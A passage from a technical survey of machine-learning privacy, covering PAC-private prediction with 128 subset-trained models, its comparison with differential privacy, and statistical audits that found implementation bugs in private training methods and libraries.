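For p = 0.01, the document has an even chance of lasting about 70 queries. For p = 0.25, it has less than an even chance of lasting beyond three. The documents people need most therefore run out of budget first, and a malicious user could use up their budgets on purpose by asking about the same subject repeatedly.

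An average over 100 test questions can hide this decline, so Zhang recommends plotting answer quality against position in the sequence. Raising M from 1 to 5 noticeably improved Wu and colleagues' retrieval but multiplied the total ε by five. Wu and colleagues suggest adding earlier answers to the collection as new documents, which can be done without increasing ε. This would help with repeated questions, though less with new questions about the same documents.

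As documents run out, the answers rely more on the language model's general knowledge. AdaPMixED also turns to its public model whenever the private predictions differ too much from the public ones, which may be when the private text would add the most. Both systems assume that the public model was not trained on the private records. If it was trained on any of them, neither system's privacy guarantee covers what it reveals about them.

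Like PATE's student, a synthetic copy of the collection avoids exhausted budgets, but it has to preserve facts that nobody has asked about yet. Wu and colleagues tested one such method, Private Evolution, and in many settings it did worse than using no documents at all, even at ε = 200. They attribute this to the method's aim of matching the overall distribution of the private text rather than the facts in it.

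## PAC-private prediction: noise set by how much retrained models disagree

PATE trains each teacher on a separate part of the data so that each record can affect only one vote, but this leaves each teacher with very little data to learn from. In PAC privacy, the data holder instead secretly picks a random half of a pool of records to train on, then adds enough noise to the answers to hide which half it was. The noise for each query depends on how much models trained on different halves disagree. This disagreement measures how much an answer depends on the training data, whereas DynaNoise's entropy score was only a guess at it.

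*PAC Privacy* (Xiao and Devadas, 2023) introduced the definition. "PAC", short for "probably approximately correct", is borrowed from learning theory. Zhu and colleagues applied the definition to classifiers in January 2026, in a paper first titled *PAC-Private Responses with Adversarial Composition*.

### Success compared with guessing

Let S be the dataset in use, drawn at random from a distribution that the attacker knows, and let R be everything the data holder releases. The attacker may have any goal, such as working out whether Ann's record is in S or identifying the whole of S. R is PAC private for that goal if no attacker, even with unlimited computing power, can achieve it with more than a stated probability. The probability of success is an average over both the draw of S and the noise.

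The limit comes from the mutual information I(S; R), which is the average distance, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, between what the attacker believes about S before and after seeing R. It is measured here in nats. Learning the result of a fair coin flip gives ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and learning which of 128 equally likely datasets was used gives ln 128, or 4.85 nats.

Let p₀ be the attacker's best chance of success by guessing, and p the chance after seeing R. Xiao and Devadas prove that

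p · ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)) ≤ I(S; R).

The proof compares the real game with a fake one, in which the attacker receives an answer generated from an independent draw of S. The KL divergence between the two games is I(S; R). Recording only whether the attacker succeeded cannot increase this divergence. In the fake game, the attacker succeeds with probability at most p₀.

For membership with even odds, p₀ is ½ and the left side is at least 2(p − ½)². This gives a simpler limit that is easy to use by hand:

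p ≤ ½ + √(I(S; R)/2).

### From spread to noise

Suppose the answer is a single number whose variance over random draws of S is v, and the data holder adds Gaussian noise of variance σ². A standard result about noisy channels says that

I(S; R) ≤ ½ ln(1 + v/σ²) ≤ v/(2σ²).

Setting σ² = v/(2B) therefore keeps the leakage within a budget of B nats. If the answer is the same for every possible S, v is zero and the formula sets the noise to zero.

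For an answer with several coordinates, the data holder finds the independent directions in which it varies. If the variances in those directions are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, the noise variance in direction i is

√λᵢ · (√λ₁ + √λ₂ + …) / (2B).

The leakage in direction i is then at most B times that direction's share of the sum of square roots, and these bounds add up to B.

The data holder can treat training as a black box, run it on many draws of S and measure the spread of the answers, without working out a sensitivity. The formula requires S to be the only source of randomness in the answer before noise is added, so Zhu and colleagues fix the random seeds used in training.

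### 128 models and one secret

Zhu and colleagues set up their system in three steps:

1. Create 128 subsets of the pool by assigning each record to 64 of them at random.
2. Train one model on each subset.
3. Choose one of the 128 subsets at random and keep the choice secret. This subset is S.

For each query, each of the 128 models votes for a label, and the system writes the vote as a list of scores, with 1 for the chosen label and 0 for the others. The system uses the spread of the 128 votes to set the amount of noise. It then adds the noise to the vote of the model trained on S and returns the label with the highest noisy score.

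Each record is in exactly half of the subsets, so an attacker who guesses its membership is right half the time. With 128 subsets, the chance of guessing S itself is below 1%, and running all 128 models is still practical. The database system *SIMD-PAC-DB* (2026) uses the same half-in, half-out design for queries.

The table applies the noise formula to queries where the models all vote for one label or split between two, with a budget of b nats per query. It gives the chance that the system returns the label that the secretly chosen model voted for.

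| Votes for the two labels | b = 2^-4 | b = 2^-8 | b = 2^-32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 and 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 127 and 1 | 97.8% | 69.2% | 50.005% |
| 120 and 8 | 76.7% | 57.2% | 50.002% |
| 64 and 64 | 63.8% | 53.5% | 50.001% |

At the smallest budget, if just one of the 128 models predicts a different label from the rest, the output is about equally likely to be either label. A label with no votes is never the output. Its score has no variance, so it gets no noise and stays at 0. The noisy scores of the other labels still add up to 1, so at least one of them is above 0.

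### What the noise scale reveals about the chosen subset

For the first query, the noise scale depends on the pool, the 128 subsets and the query, but not on which subset is S, because the system computes the spread from all 128 votes. The definition assumes that the attacker knows the pool, the subsets and the training method. Such an attacker could train the 128 models and calculate the noise scale, and so learns nothing about S from it.

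### Why separate calibration fails

This reasoning covers only one answer. An attacker learns from earlier answers, so noise calculated as if they had seen none can be too small.

Suppose 127 models predict "cat" and the model for subset 17 predicts "dog". If all the subsets are equally likely, the variance of the "dog" score is (1/128) · (127/128), or 0.0078, so the noise is small. But suppose an attacker has concluded from earlier answers that S is either subset 17 or subset 40, with equal probability. For this attacker the variance is 0.25, 32 times larger, so at small budgets the answer leaks about 32 times the amount intended. An attacker who chooses each query after reading the earlier answers can look for queries like this one.

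Drawing a new S for every query would stop the attacker from building up knowledge of S. Zhu and colleagues reject this option because an attacker wants to know whether a record was *ever* used, and after many draws almost every record would have been in S at least once.

An earlier theorem by Xiao does cover a fixed S and adaptive queries. Let b′ be the most that one answer could leak to an attacker with any beliefs at all. The total B_t after t answers is then bounded by

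B_t = B_(t−1) + min(b′, b + b′ · √(2B_(t−1))).

If b′ is much larger than b, this total grows with the square of the number of answers. Making b′ as small as b requires setting the noise for the worst possible beliefs, which loses the benefit of measuring the actual spread.

### Tracking the attacker's beliefs

Zhu and colleagues' repair is for the data holder to calculate what an ideal attacker would believe about S, and to set the noise for that attacker. The system starts by giving every subset a probability of 1/128. For each query it then does the following:

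1. Compute the spread of the 128 votes, weighting each subset by its current probability.
2. Set the noise for a budget of b and answer the query.
3. Multiply each subset's probability by the likelihood of the noisy scores if that subset were S, then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

The third step is Bayes' rule, and an attacker who saw the noisy scores would do the same calculation. In the example above, the system would also have narrowed S down to subsets 17 and 40, and would use 32 times the noise variance.

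The proof that leakage adds up linearly is short. Let H_t be the history of queries and noisy scores up to query t. Mutual information obeys a chain rule, so the total splits into two terms for each query:

I(S; H_T) = Σ [ I(S; query t | H_(t−1)) + I(S; scores t | query t, H_(t−1)) ].

The first term is zero, because the attacker chooses the query using only the history and their own randomness. The second is at most b, because the system set the noise for exactly the beliefs that the history implies. The total after T answers is therefore at most bT.

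From the second query on, the noise scale depends indirectly on S, through the earlier noisy scores. This is safe because the total leakage already includes what those scores reveal, just as a hospital may use an already published noisy count to choose its next noise level. Users see only the winning label, so they learn less than the attacker in the proof.

### A million answers on CIFAR-10

At b = 2^-32, each answer has a budget of 2.33 × 10^-10 nats. A million answers use 2.33 × 10^-4 nats, and the limit on a membership attacker's success is

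½ + √(0.000233/2) = 0.5 + 0.0108 = 51.08%.

For the same number of answers, the limit is about 67% at b = 2^-24, and at b = 2^-20 the theorem no longer limits the attacker.

The table shows Zhu and colleagues' test accuracies. The last column comes from a version that adds noise to the models' confidence scores instead of their votes.

| Dataset | Trained on the whole pool, no noise | Trained on half, no noise | Votes, b = 2^-32 | Confidence scores, b = 2^-32 |
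|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.37% | 95.80% | 87.79% | 33.41% |
| CIFAR-100 | 84.02% | 77.79% | 56.11% | 31.61% |
| Census income | 87.39% | 87.17% | 85.84% | 50.16% |
| Bank marketing | 91.98% | 91.69% | 90.29% | 50.19% |
| IMDb reviews | 87.10% | 85.13% | 69.10% | 50.04% |
| AG News | 91.61% | 90.44% | 79.25% | 38.29% |

Voting matters because models that agree on the label still give it slightly different confidences. Those differences require noise on every query, and at this budget the noise is large enough to hide the answer.

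On CIFAR-10, accuracy hardly changes between b = 2^-16 (87.90%) and b = 2^-32 (87.79%), although the budget shrinks by a factor of 65,536. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the stability of the predictions. The table of votes also supports a less favourable explanation. By b = 2^-16, the answer to any query on which the models disagree is already close to a random pick from the labels that received votes, so more noise can do little to lower accuracy. The noise still nearly triples the error rate on CIFAR-10, from 4.2% to 12.2%. On IMDb, where guessing between the two classes would score 50%, it removes nearly half of the model's lead over guessing.

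### Attacks on the system

Zhu and colleagues attacked their own system using the exact probabilities of the 128 subsets, the best possible way to interpret its answers. At b = 2^-24, the attack averaged 50.47% accuracy after a million queries, far below the limit of 67%. At b = 2^-12, where there is no useful limit, the attack identified every member after 600,000 queries.

The attacker in these tests spread their queries over the whole pool, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a better choice of queries might reveal more. Suppose an attacker instead uses all one million queries on one picture that every model trained on it labels "dog" and every other model labels "cat". At b = 2^-24, each answer matches the chosen model's vote with probability 50.014%. Over a million answers, that small bias would let the attacker guess the picture's membership correctly about 61% of the time, which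 is within the theorem's limit but well above the measured average.

The theorem covers this attack because it limits the leakage for each record separately. It would also rule out the "name and shame" defence that Aerni and colleagues used to criticise average measurements. Publishing one person's membership leaks 0.69 nats, about 3,000 times the total budget for a million answers at 2^-32 nats each.

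### A student that anyone can query

Even a large privacy budget eventually runs out, so Zhu and colleagues also trained a student model on the private answers, as PATE does. The system labelled 210,000 ImageNet pictures from the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. At b = 2^-32, this used 4.89 × 10^-5 nats, which limits a membership attacker's success rate to 50.49% however often people query the student.

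Only 58.66% of the private labels were correct. A statistical test kept a label only if the noisy scores clearly ruled out every alternative. This left 40% of the pictures labelled, with over 95% of those labels correct. The student reached 91.86% accuracy on CIFAR-10, four points better than the private answers it learned from. For comparison, Zhu and colleagues cite 94.7% for differentially private training at ε = 1, starting from a model trained on ImageNet.

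At this budget, a query on which the models split between two labels passes the test only about 2% of the time, so the student learns almost entirely from pictures on which all 128 models agree. Every record in the pool is in at least one model's training set.

### Extending the method to text

*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani, 2026) uses the same design to generate text. The pool holds 2,048 Wikipedia articles and 16 planted canaries. Each of the 128 models is GPT-2 with a small set of extra weights, trained on half of the pool. For each token, the original GPT-2 proposes 200 candidates and the 128 models vote among them. When the system samples tokens instead of always taking each model's top candidate, the models share their random numbers, as in Hot PATE, so that chance alone does not make them disagree.

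All 128 models agreed on 83% of tokens, and those tokens needed no noise. When each model voted for its most probable token, the system at b = 2^-32 predicted the next token correctly 42.4% of the time, compared with 38.2% for the original GPT-2 and 43.9% for a model trained on all the articles without privacy. The limit of 51.08% now applies to a million tokens, which is only 2,000 replies of 500 tokens each.

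Because S has only 128 possible values, the leakage can be estimated directly by comparing ln 128 with the uncertainty that remains in the system's probability distribution over S. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani found that the leakage was about 17% of the privacy budget counted as used. This is probably because the system counts b against the budget for every token, including the unanimous ones, which leak nothing about S. In separate tests, between 16% and 17% of tokens were contested, which fits this explanation.

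### "The same guarantee" as differential privacy

Zhu and colleagues describe the 51.08% limit as the same guarantee that (0.04, 10^-5)-differential privacy provides. The formula for a membership attacker's success does give 51.08% when ε = 0.043 and δ = 10^-5. But that formula describes one consequence of differential privacy, for an attacker whose target is equally likely to be a member or a non-member. Two privacy definitions can give the same limit on this attacker's success while allowing very different failures.

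If a system publishes the full list of records in S with probability r and otherwise publishes nothing, the mutual information between S and its output is r · ln 128. A budget of 2.33 × 10^-4 nats allows r to be as high as 4.8 × 10^-5, or about 1 in 21,000. Differential privacy with δ = 10^-5 would limit the probability of such a disclosure to 1 in 100,000.

The gap is wider for an attacker who accuses only when confident. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, (0.043, 10^-5)-differential privacy limits the true positive rate to 0.105%, so if members and non-members are equally likely, at most just over half of the accusations can be correct. The mutual information budget allows a true positive rate of up to 0.29%, at which about three quarters of the accusations would be correct.

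These are the worst systems that the budget would permit. The real system adds Gaussian noise and leaks more smoothly. For the picture that half the models label "dog", a million answers at b = 2^-32 would give a true positive rate of only about 0.11%. A data holder who relies on this low rate needs to argue from the details of the noise, because the bound on mutual information does not guarantee it.

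The average also covers the choice of S. When only the model for subset 17 disagrees with the rest, the noisy scores leak about 127 times the budget if S is subset 17, and 1/127 of the budget if S is any other subset. The average over all 128 subsets is the budget. The blog "Ted is writing things" explains that some versions of differential privacy also average the privacy loss, but over possible outputs. These versions must still hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets.

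### Is the record in the pool at all?

In both Xiao and Devadas's definition of membership and Zhu and colleagues' version, the attacker has the complete pool, so the guarantee covers only which half of the pool is S. An attacker who does not know whether Ann's record is in the pool can learn that from the answers, and the noise makes this easier.

Suppose models label a picture "dog" if they trained on it and "cat" if they did not. If the picture is in the pool, the vote is 64 to 64, and at b = 2^-32 the answers are nearly coin flips. If it is not in the pool, all 128 models vote "cat" and the system adds no noise, so the answer is always "cat". A single "dog" therefore proves that the picture is in the pool. When it is, ten queries produce at least one "dog" with 99.9% probability, yet the system counts less than three billionths of a nat of leakage for all ten.

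As with the five debts, one pool produces no noise and a neighbouring pool produces a great deal. Differential privacy between the two pools would need a δ of at least 0.5 for one answer, and δ approaches 1 as queries are repeated.

The picture is an extreme case, since real models will rarely split so cleanly. But classifiers memorise mislabelled pictures, and at this budget, even one model that disagrees with the rest makes the answer a coin flip.

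Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani's canary tests show the effect, though they designed them for another purpose. Ordinary training did not make any model vote for a canary, so they forced the 64 models whose subsets contained a canary to vote for it. At b = 2^-16, the system produced the canary between 49% and 51% of the time, whether or not it was in S. They conclude that hiding membership does not stop a system from repeating memorised text. The system can only output a token that has at least one vote, so it would never have produced the canary if the canary had not been in the pool.

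A more basic difficulty is that a model trained on the entire pool, with no noise, satisfies the definition perfectly. Its answers do not depend on S, so they contain no information about it, and an attacker's chance of guessing membership in S correctly stays at 50%. S would have no role in such a system, but every record in the pool also influences the answers in Zhu and colleagues' system, because all 128 models help to set the noise and determine which labels can come out. When they reject redrawing S, they judge by whether a record was ever used, and by that standard their own system has used the whole pool.

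How much this matters depends on what is sensitive. If a hospital's pool consists of patients with one disease, knowing that a patient is in the pool reveals the diagnosis, and knowing that the patient is also in S reveals nothing more about them, because S is drawn at random. The guarantee suits a company that trains on part of a public pool, such as a collection of web pages, and wants to hide which pages its model used.

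The same difference affects comparisons of accuracy. Zhu and colleagues found that the accuracy of a differentially private vote like PATE's fell to the level of random guessing as the number of queries grew, while their own system's accuracy levelled off. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani compared their system with PMixED, the predecessor of AdaPMixED, with both set to the same limit on membership attacks. Their system kept 98% of the accuracy that its private models added to the public model, and PMixED kept at most 56%. But PATE and PMixED hide whether a record is in the collection at all, and part of their loss of accuracy comes from that protection.

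### The case for PAC privacy

Zhu and colleagues agree that differential privacy gives the stronger guarantee and that the two definitions mean different things. They defend PAC privacy on practical grounds. It works automatically with any training method, whereas bounding sensitivity takes expert effort and is not always possible. Models that generalise well need less noise because their retrained versions agree more, and one budget covers every kind of attack. For example, an attacker trying to identify S exactly starts with a success rate of 1/128 (0.78%), and a million answers with a budget of 2^-32 each raise it to at most 0.98%.

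Xiao and Devadas add that a bound on how much likelihoods can change does not by itself determine how hard it is to reconstruct someone's data, because that depends on what the attacker knew beforehand, which PAC privacy makes explicit. They also show that differential privacy implies PAC privacy under suitable assumptions about the attacker's prior knowledge, but the reverse is generally false.

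Critics have seldom addressed PAC privacy by name, but there is an older dispute about guarantees of this type. *The Pitfalls of Average-Case Differential Privacy*, a post on differentialprivacy.org, warns against weakening the definition by assuming that the data come from some distribution. The usual worry is that the assumption may be false. PAC-private prediction avoids this problem for S, because the data holder draws S at random, but not for the pool, which nobody drew from a known distribution.

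### Unused budget and a related definition

*Breaking the Gaussian Barrier* (Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2025) criticises PAC privacy for adding too much noise. PAC privacy calculates the noise from the answer's spread as if the answer were Gaussian. Zhang and Vorobeychik prove that the resulting bound is exact only if the answer is Gaussian, which votes are not. For example, an even split between two labels cannot reveal more than 0.69 nats about S, but the formula still adds noise to meet a budget of 2 nats.

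Residual-PAC privacy measures how much uncertainty about S remains after the release, instead of how much information has leaked. The method chooses the noise by modelling a game in which the data holder picks the least disruptive noise that leaves enough uncertainty, and an attacker responds with the best possible inference. In the experiments in the published version, *Residual-PAC Privacy*, this gave more accurate results than both ordinary PAC privacy and differential privacy.

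This improvement would make little difference at the budgets used for predictions. When the noise is much larger than the signal, leakage depends almost entirely on the variance of the answer, whatever its distribution, so the Gaussian bound is very nearly exact at 2^-32. Deducting nothing from the budget for unanimous answers would save far more. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani estimate that a rule based on the actual votes could make the budget last almost six times as long, but nobody has yet proved such a rule safe against an attacker who can influence the deductions.

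Izzo and co-authors proposed a narrower guarantee in 2022, called membership inference privacy. It also relies on training on a random subset of a larger dataset, but it limits only the success of membership attacks, whereas PAC-private prediction uses mutual information to cover other attack goals too. Differential privacy implies membership inference privacy, which can sometimes be achieved with less noise. Their method can be added to any algorithm whose output is continuous, including one that trains a model's weights. Like PAC-private prediction, it protects only the choice of the subset, so someone who needs to hide that they are in the larger dataset needs a different guarantee.

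## Audits that found a claimed guarantee to be false

A privacy proof covers an algorithm as designed, but the program that people run may differ from it, and the difference is rarely obvious from the output. Suppose the hospital that publishes its count of diabetics claims ε = 0.5, which requires Laplace noise of scale 2. A programming mistake halves the scale to 1, which raises the true ε to 1. The published counts still look random. They are also more accurate, since 95% of them fall within 3 of the true number instead of 6, so users have no reason to complain.

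### Turning guesses into a lower bound on ε

A privacy audit looks for such mistakes by attacking the program. Differential privacy limits an attacker's true positive rate (TPR) to e^ε times the false positive rate (FPR), plus δ. An auditor measures both rates and solves for ε:

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR).

Swapping the roles of the two datasets gives a second bound, and the auditor keeps the larger. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026), which audits a generator of synthetic data, sets out both. The procedure has four steps:

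1. Choose two neighbouring datasets, D and D′, and a rule for guessing from the output which one the program used.
2. Run the program many times on each dataset, with fresh randomness, and count how often the rule answers "D′".
3. To allow for luck, replace the TPR with a lower confidence limit and the FPR with an upper one. Auditors usually use the Clopper–Pearson method, which calculates these limits exactly from the binomial distribution.
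4. Put the limits into the formula. If the result is above the claimed ε, the claim is false, at the chosen level of confidence.

For the hospital, let the true count be 120 in D and 121 in D′, and guess D′ whenever the published number is at least 121. In 1,000 runs on each dataset, the faulty program would lead to this guess about 500 times on D′ and 184 times on D. For 95% confidence overall, each limit needs 97.5%. The TPR is then at least 46.9% and the FPR at most 20.9%, so

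ε ≥ ln(0.469/0.209) = 0.81.

This refutes the claim of 0.5, although it falls short of the true value of 1.

The number of runs also limits which claims an audit of this kind can refute. Even if the rule made no mistakes in 1,000 runs on each dataset, the lower bound on ε would be only 5.6. Refuting a claim of ε = 8 would take about 11,000 runs on each dataset with no mistakes.

### A training method with too little noise

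*Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) audited Backpropagation Clipping, a newly published method for training neural networks privately. The method's designers reported 98.9% accuracy on the MNIST digits with ε = 0.21 and δ = 10^-5, which Tramèr and colleagues describe as a 30-fold improvement on the state of the art.

The auditors used the ordinary MNIST training set as D, and made D′ by adding one mislabelled digit with a checkerboard pattern in the corner. They picked this digit from 25 candidates by training 1,000 models on each, and trained another 2,000 models to choose a loss threshold. They then discarded all these models and trained 100,000 new ones on each dataset.

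The loss on the extra digit fell below the threshold for 4,922 of the models trained on it (true positives) and 174 of the others (false positives). With 174 false positives, the claimed guarantee would allow only about 216 true positives. The confidence limits were at least 4,491 true positives and at most 274 false positives per 100,000 models, which put ε above 2.79, more than 13 times the claimed value, with a chance of error below one in ten billion. Training a thousand models, which takes about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to reject the claim with 99% confidence.

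The program added 4,096 times too little noise because it wrongly divided the cap on each image's influence by the batch size of 4,096. It had averaged the loss over the batch before applying the cap, so the cap itself was the correct sensitivity. The designers accepted the finding and began increasing the noise to the correct level, which lowers accuracy significantly. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier implementations with very similar errors.

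### Sums in software libraries

Code that follows the algorithm can still underestimate sensitivity, because computer arithmetic is not exact. In *Widespread Underestimation of Sensitivity in Differentially Private Libraries*, Casacuberta, Shoemate and colleagues (2022) found this problem in how essentially every library they examined computes sums. Private training and most private statistics are based on sums.

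One cause of false guarantees is overflow. An 8-bit counter holds numbers from 0 to 255, and adding 1 to 255 returns it to 0, so a person who contributes 1 can change the total by 255. With 64-bit integers, Casacuberta and colleagues constructed datasets of 131,073 records whose sum had more than 65,000 times the expected sensitivity.

Rounding has a similar effect on decimal numbers. If a computer keeps three significant digits, it stores 1,000 + 4 as 1,000 and 1,000 + 6 as 1,010, so changing one value by 2 changes the total by 10. Over about a billion records, repeated rounding in the standard 64-bit format can multiply the sensitivity by 33. With 32-bit numbers, just reordering 25 million records can change the sum by 8 million times the most that one person's data should be able to change it.

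The rounding attacks worked on libraries from Google and IBM, as well as on OpenDP, SmartNoise and Chorus. In one test of a mechanism with a claimed ε of 0.5, the attack identified the dataset in all but 3 of 20,000 runs. If each dataset is equally likely, an attack on a mechanism that actually had an ε of 0.5 would make at least about 7,550 errors on average.

The datasets in these tests were artificial. But on a system that lets analysts write their own formula for each record, an attacker can convert real records into one of two such datasets, depending on one person's secret. The maintainers of all the affected libraries said they were working on fixes. Casacuberta and colleagues suggest several, such as converting decimals to integers and checking in advance that the sum cannot overflow.

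### Auditing noise that varies with the data

In both cases, the noise was too small but had the same scale for every dataset. If the scale depends on the data, the auditor also needs to measure how much repeated answers vary.

Suppose a company claims that 100 answers to the same query have a total ε of 1, with δ = 10^-5. An auditor finds two neighbouring datasets like those in the earlier example of two Gaussians. The true answer is 0 for both, but the noise has variance 1 for the first and 2 for the second. Each run collects 100 answers. The table shows the expected results of 1,000 runs on each dataset for three guessing rules.

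| Guess the second dataset if | Correct, second dataset | Wrong, first dataset | Lower bound on ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| the average is above 0 | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| the average is above 0.2 | 79 | 23 | 0.6 |
| the sample variance is above 1.4 | 990 | 5 | 4.4 |

The first rule detects no difference between the datasets, because the averages are centred on 0 for both. The second detects a small difference, because noisier answers produce extreme averages more often, but not enough to refute the claim. The third detects more than enough to refute it.

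In a real system, the average and the spread may both change, so the rule should use both. An auditor could train a classifier on the mean, variance and extremes of each batch of answers, then freeze it and test it on new runs. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (Ribero, Schrab and Gretton, 2026) compared several general tests for telling two distributions apart and found none consistently best.

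An auditor of a defence such as DynaNoise would have to retrain the classifier for every run, with and without a target record such as a mislabelled picture. *DP-Auditorium* (2023), a software library for auditing, includes tools that search for pairs of datasets that reveal violations of differential privacy.

*Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) describes a quicker method for auditors who have the source code. They run the program on one dataset and record the output of every step that adds noise, then run it on a neighbouring dataset with the recorded outputs substituted. If the noise scale still differs between the two runs, it must depend on private data that the privacy accounting does not cover. In the example above, this would expose the problem after one run on each dataset.

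Cebere and colleagues tested 12 open-source libraries and reported 13 privacy violations. In Synthcity, which generates synthetic data, one setting could reduce the noise scale to zero, so the program released exact values. Opacus, a library for private training, calculated a training parameter from the exact number of records, which is private if neighbouring datasets differ by adding or removing a record.

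The replay test checks whether the noise scale changes, but smooth sensitivity changes it without breaking differential privacy. So a developer who used smooth sensitivity would have to treat the whole mechanism as one component and audit its outputs statistically.

### Audits from a single training run

Few organisations can train a large model thousands of times to audit it. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) describes an audit that needs only one run. The auditor creates many canaries, flips a coin for each to decide whether to include it, and trains one model. The auditor then guesses which canaries were included, and may skip the uncertain ones.

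With ε = 1 and δ = 0, each guess has at most a 73% chance of being right. If an auditor made 1,000 guesses and got 800 right, ε would have to be at least 1.25, with 95% confidence. The canaries all affect the same model, so the guesses are not independent, but the proof allows for this.

These bounds are often well below the true ε. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett, 2025) discusses evidence that for some algorithms the gap remains however many canaries the auditor uses. This is partly because reducing each canary's score to a yes-or-no guess discards information. *Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) keeps the scores and fits separate normal distributions to the included and excluded canaries, each with its own mean and variance, so a difference in spread also counts as evidence.

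They compared this with the 2023 method and a 2025 refinement by Mahloujifar and co-authors. They used all three to audit DP-SGD on CIFAR-10 with a claimed ε of 8, first with correct code and then with planted errors. The auditor could see every noisy training step.

| Code | True ε | 2023 bound | 2025 bound | 2026 bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.00 | 3.33 | 4.70 | 6.65 |
| Noise set for half the clipping limit | 21.98 | 5.54 | 9.40 | 15.84 |
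| Twice the training steps, same noise | 12.12 | 4.32 | 6.65 | 9.78 |
| Twice the stated sampling rate | 18.88 | 5.53 | 9.37 | 16.16 |

An audit detects an error only if its bound is above 8. The 2023 method detected none of the three errors, the 2025 method detected two, and the 2026 method detected all three. Unlike the older methods, the 2026 method assumes that the scores are close to normally distributed. Agrawal and colleagues show that this holds closely for DP-SGD, but an auditor would have to check it again for a different mechanism.

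Other recent audits save effort by stopping early. *Sequentially Auditing Differential Privacy* (González, Dulce Rubio and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by a new factor after each pair of outputs. If the privacy claim is true, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the auditor can stop and reject the claim as soon as it does. This reduced the number of outputs needed from 50,000 to a few hundred in some tests, and exposed a faulty version of DP-SGD before one training run had finished. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) removes the need to assign canaries at random, so an auditor can test an already trained model.

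### False alarms and missed violations

An audit at 95% confidence should wrongly reject a true claim at most 5% of the time. Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, found that many published audits do not meet this standard. The auditors tried many thresholds on the same scores and reported the one that gave the highest ε, which favours thresholds that did well by chance. In simulated audits of a correct mechanism, this led to wrongly rejecting the true claim up to 19.4% of the time.

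Dorseuil and colleagues then recalculated the bounds from five earlier papers using valid methods, and the results were 5% to 93% lower. The largest drop was for a mechanism with a theoretical ε of 1, where the bound fell from 0.54 to 0.04. Some of the drop is due to the valid methods being overcautious. The simplest remedy is to choose the threshold on separate runs, as Tramèr and colleagues did. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* knowingly kept the usual shortcuts, partly because inflated bounds would make its own defence look as bad as possible.

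An audit that finds no violation does not show that a guarantee is true (*Practical Auditing of Differentially Private Graph Release Mechanisms*, 2026), because the auditor may have chosen the wrong pair of datasets or a weak guessing rule. For example, earlier audits of MST and AIM, two methods for generating synthetic data, gave a lower bound of zero on ε when the claimed value was 1. *Tight Auditing of Differential Privacy in MST and AIM* (2026) used a better audit and obtained a bound close to the theoretical value.

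Audits are especially likely to miss rare failures. A system that publishes its entire dataset once in every 10,000 runs violates any guarantee with δ = 10^-5 and a reasonable ε, but an auditor who runs it 1,000 times has a 90% chance of never seeing this happen. A proof can rule out such a failure if it covers the program as written, including its arithmetic. Casacuberta and colleagues found the faulty sums while writing such proofs for OpenDP.
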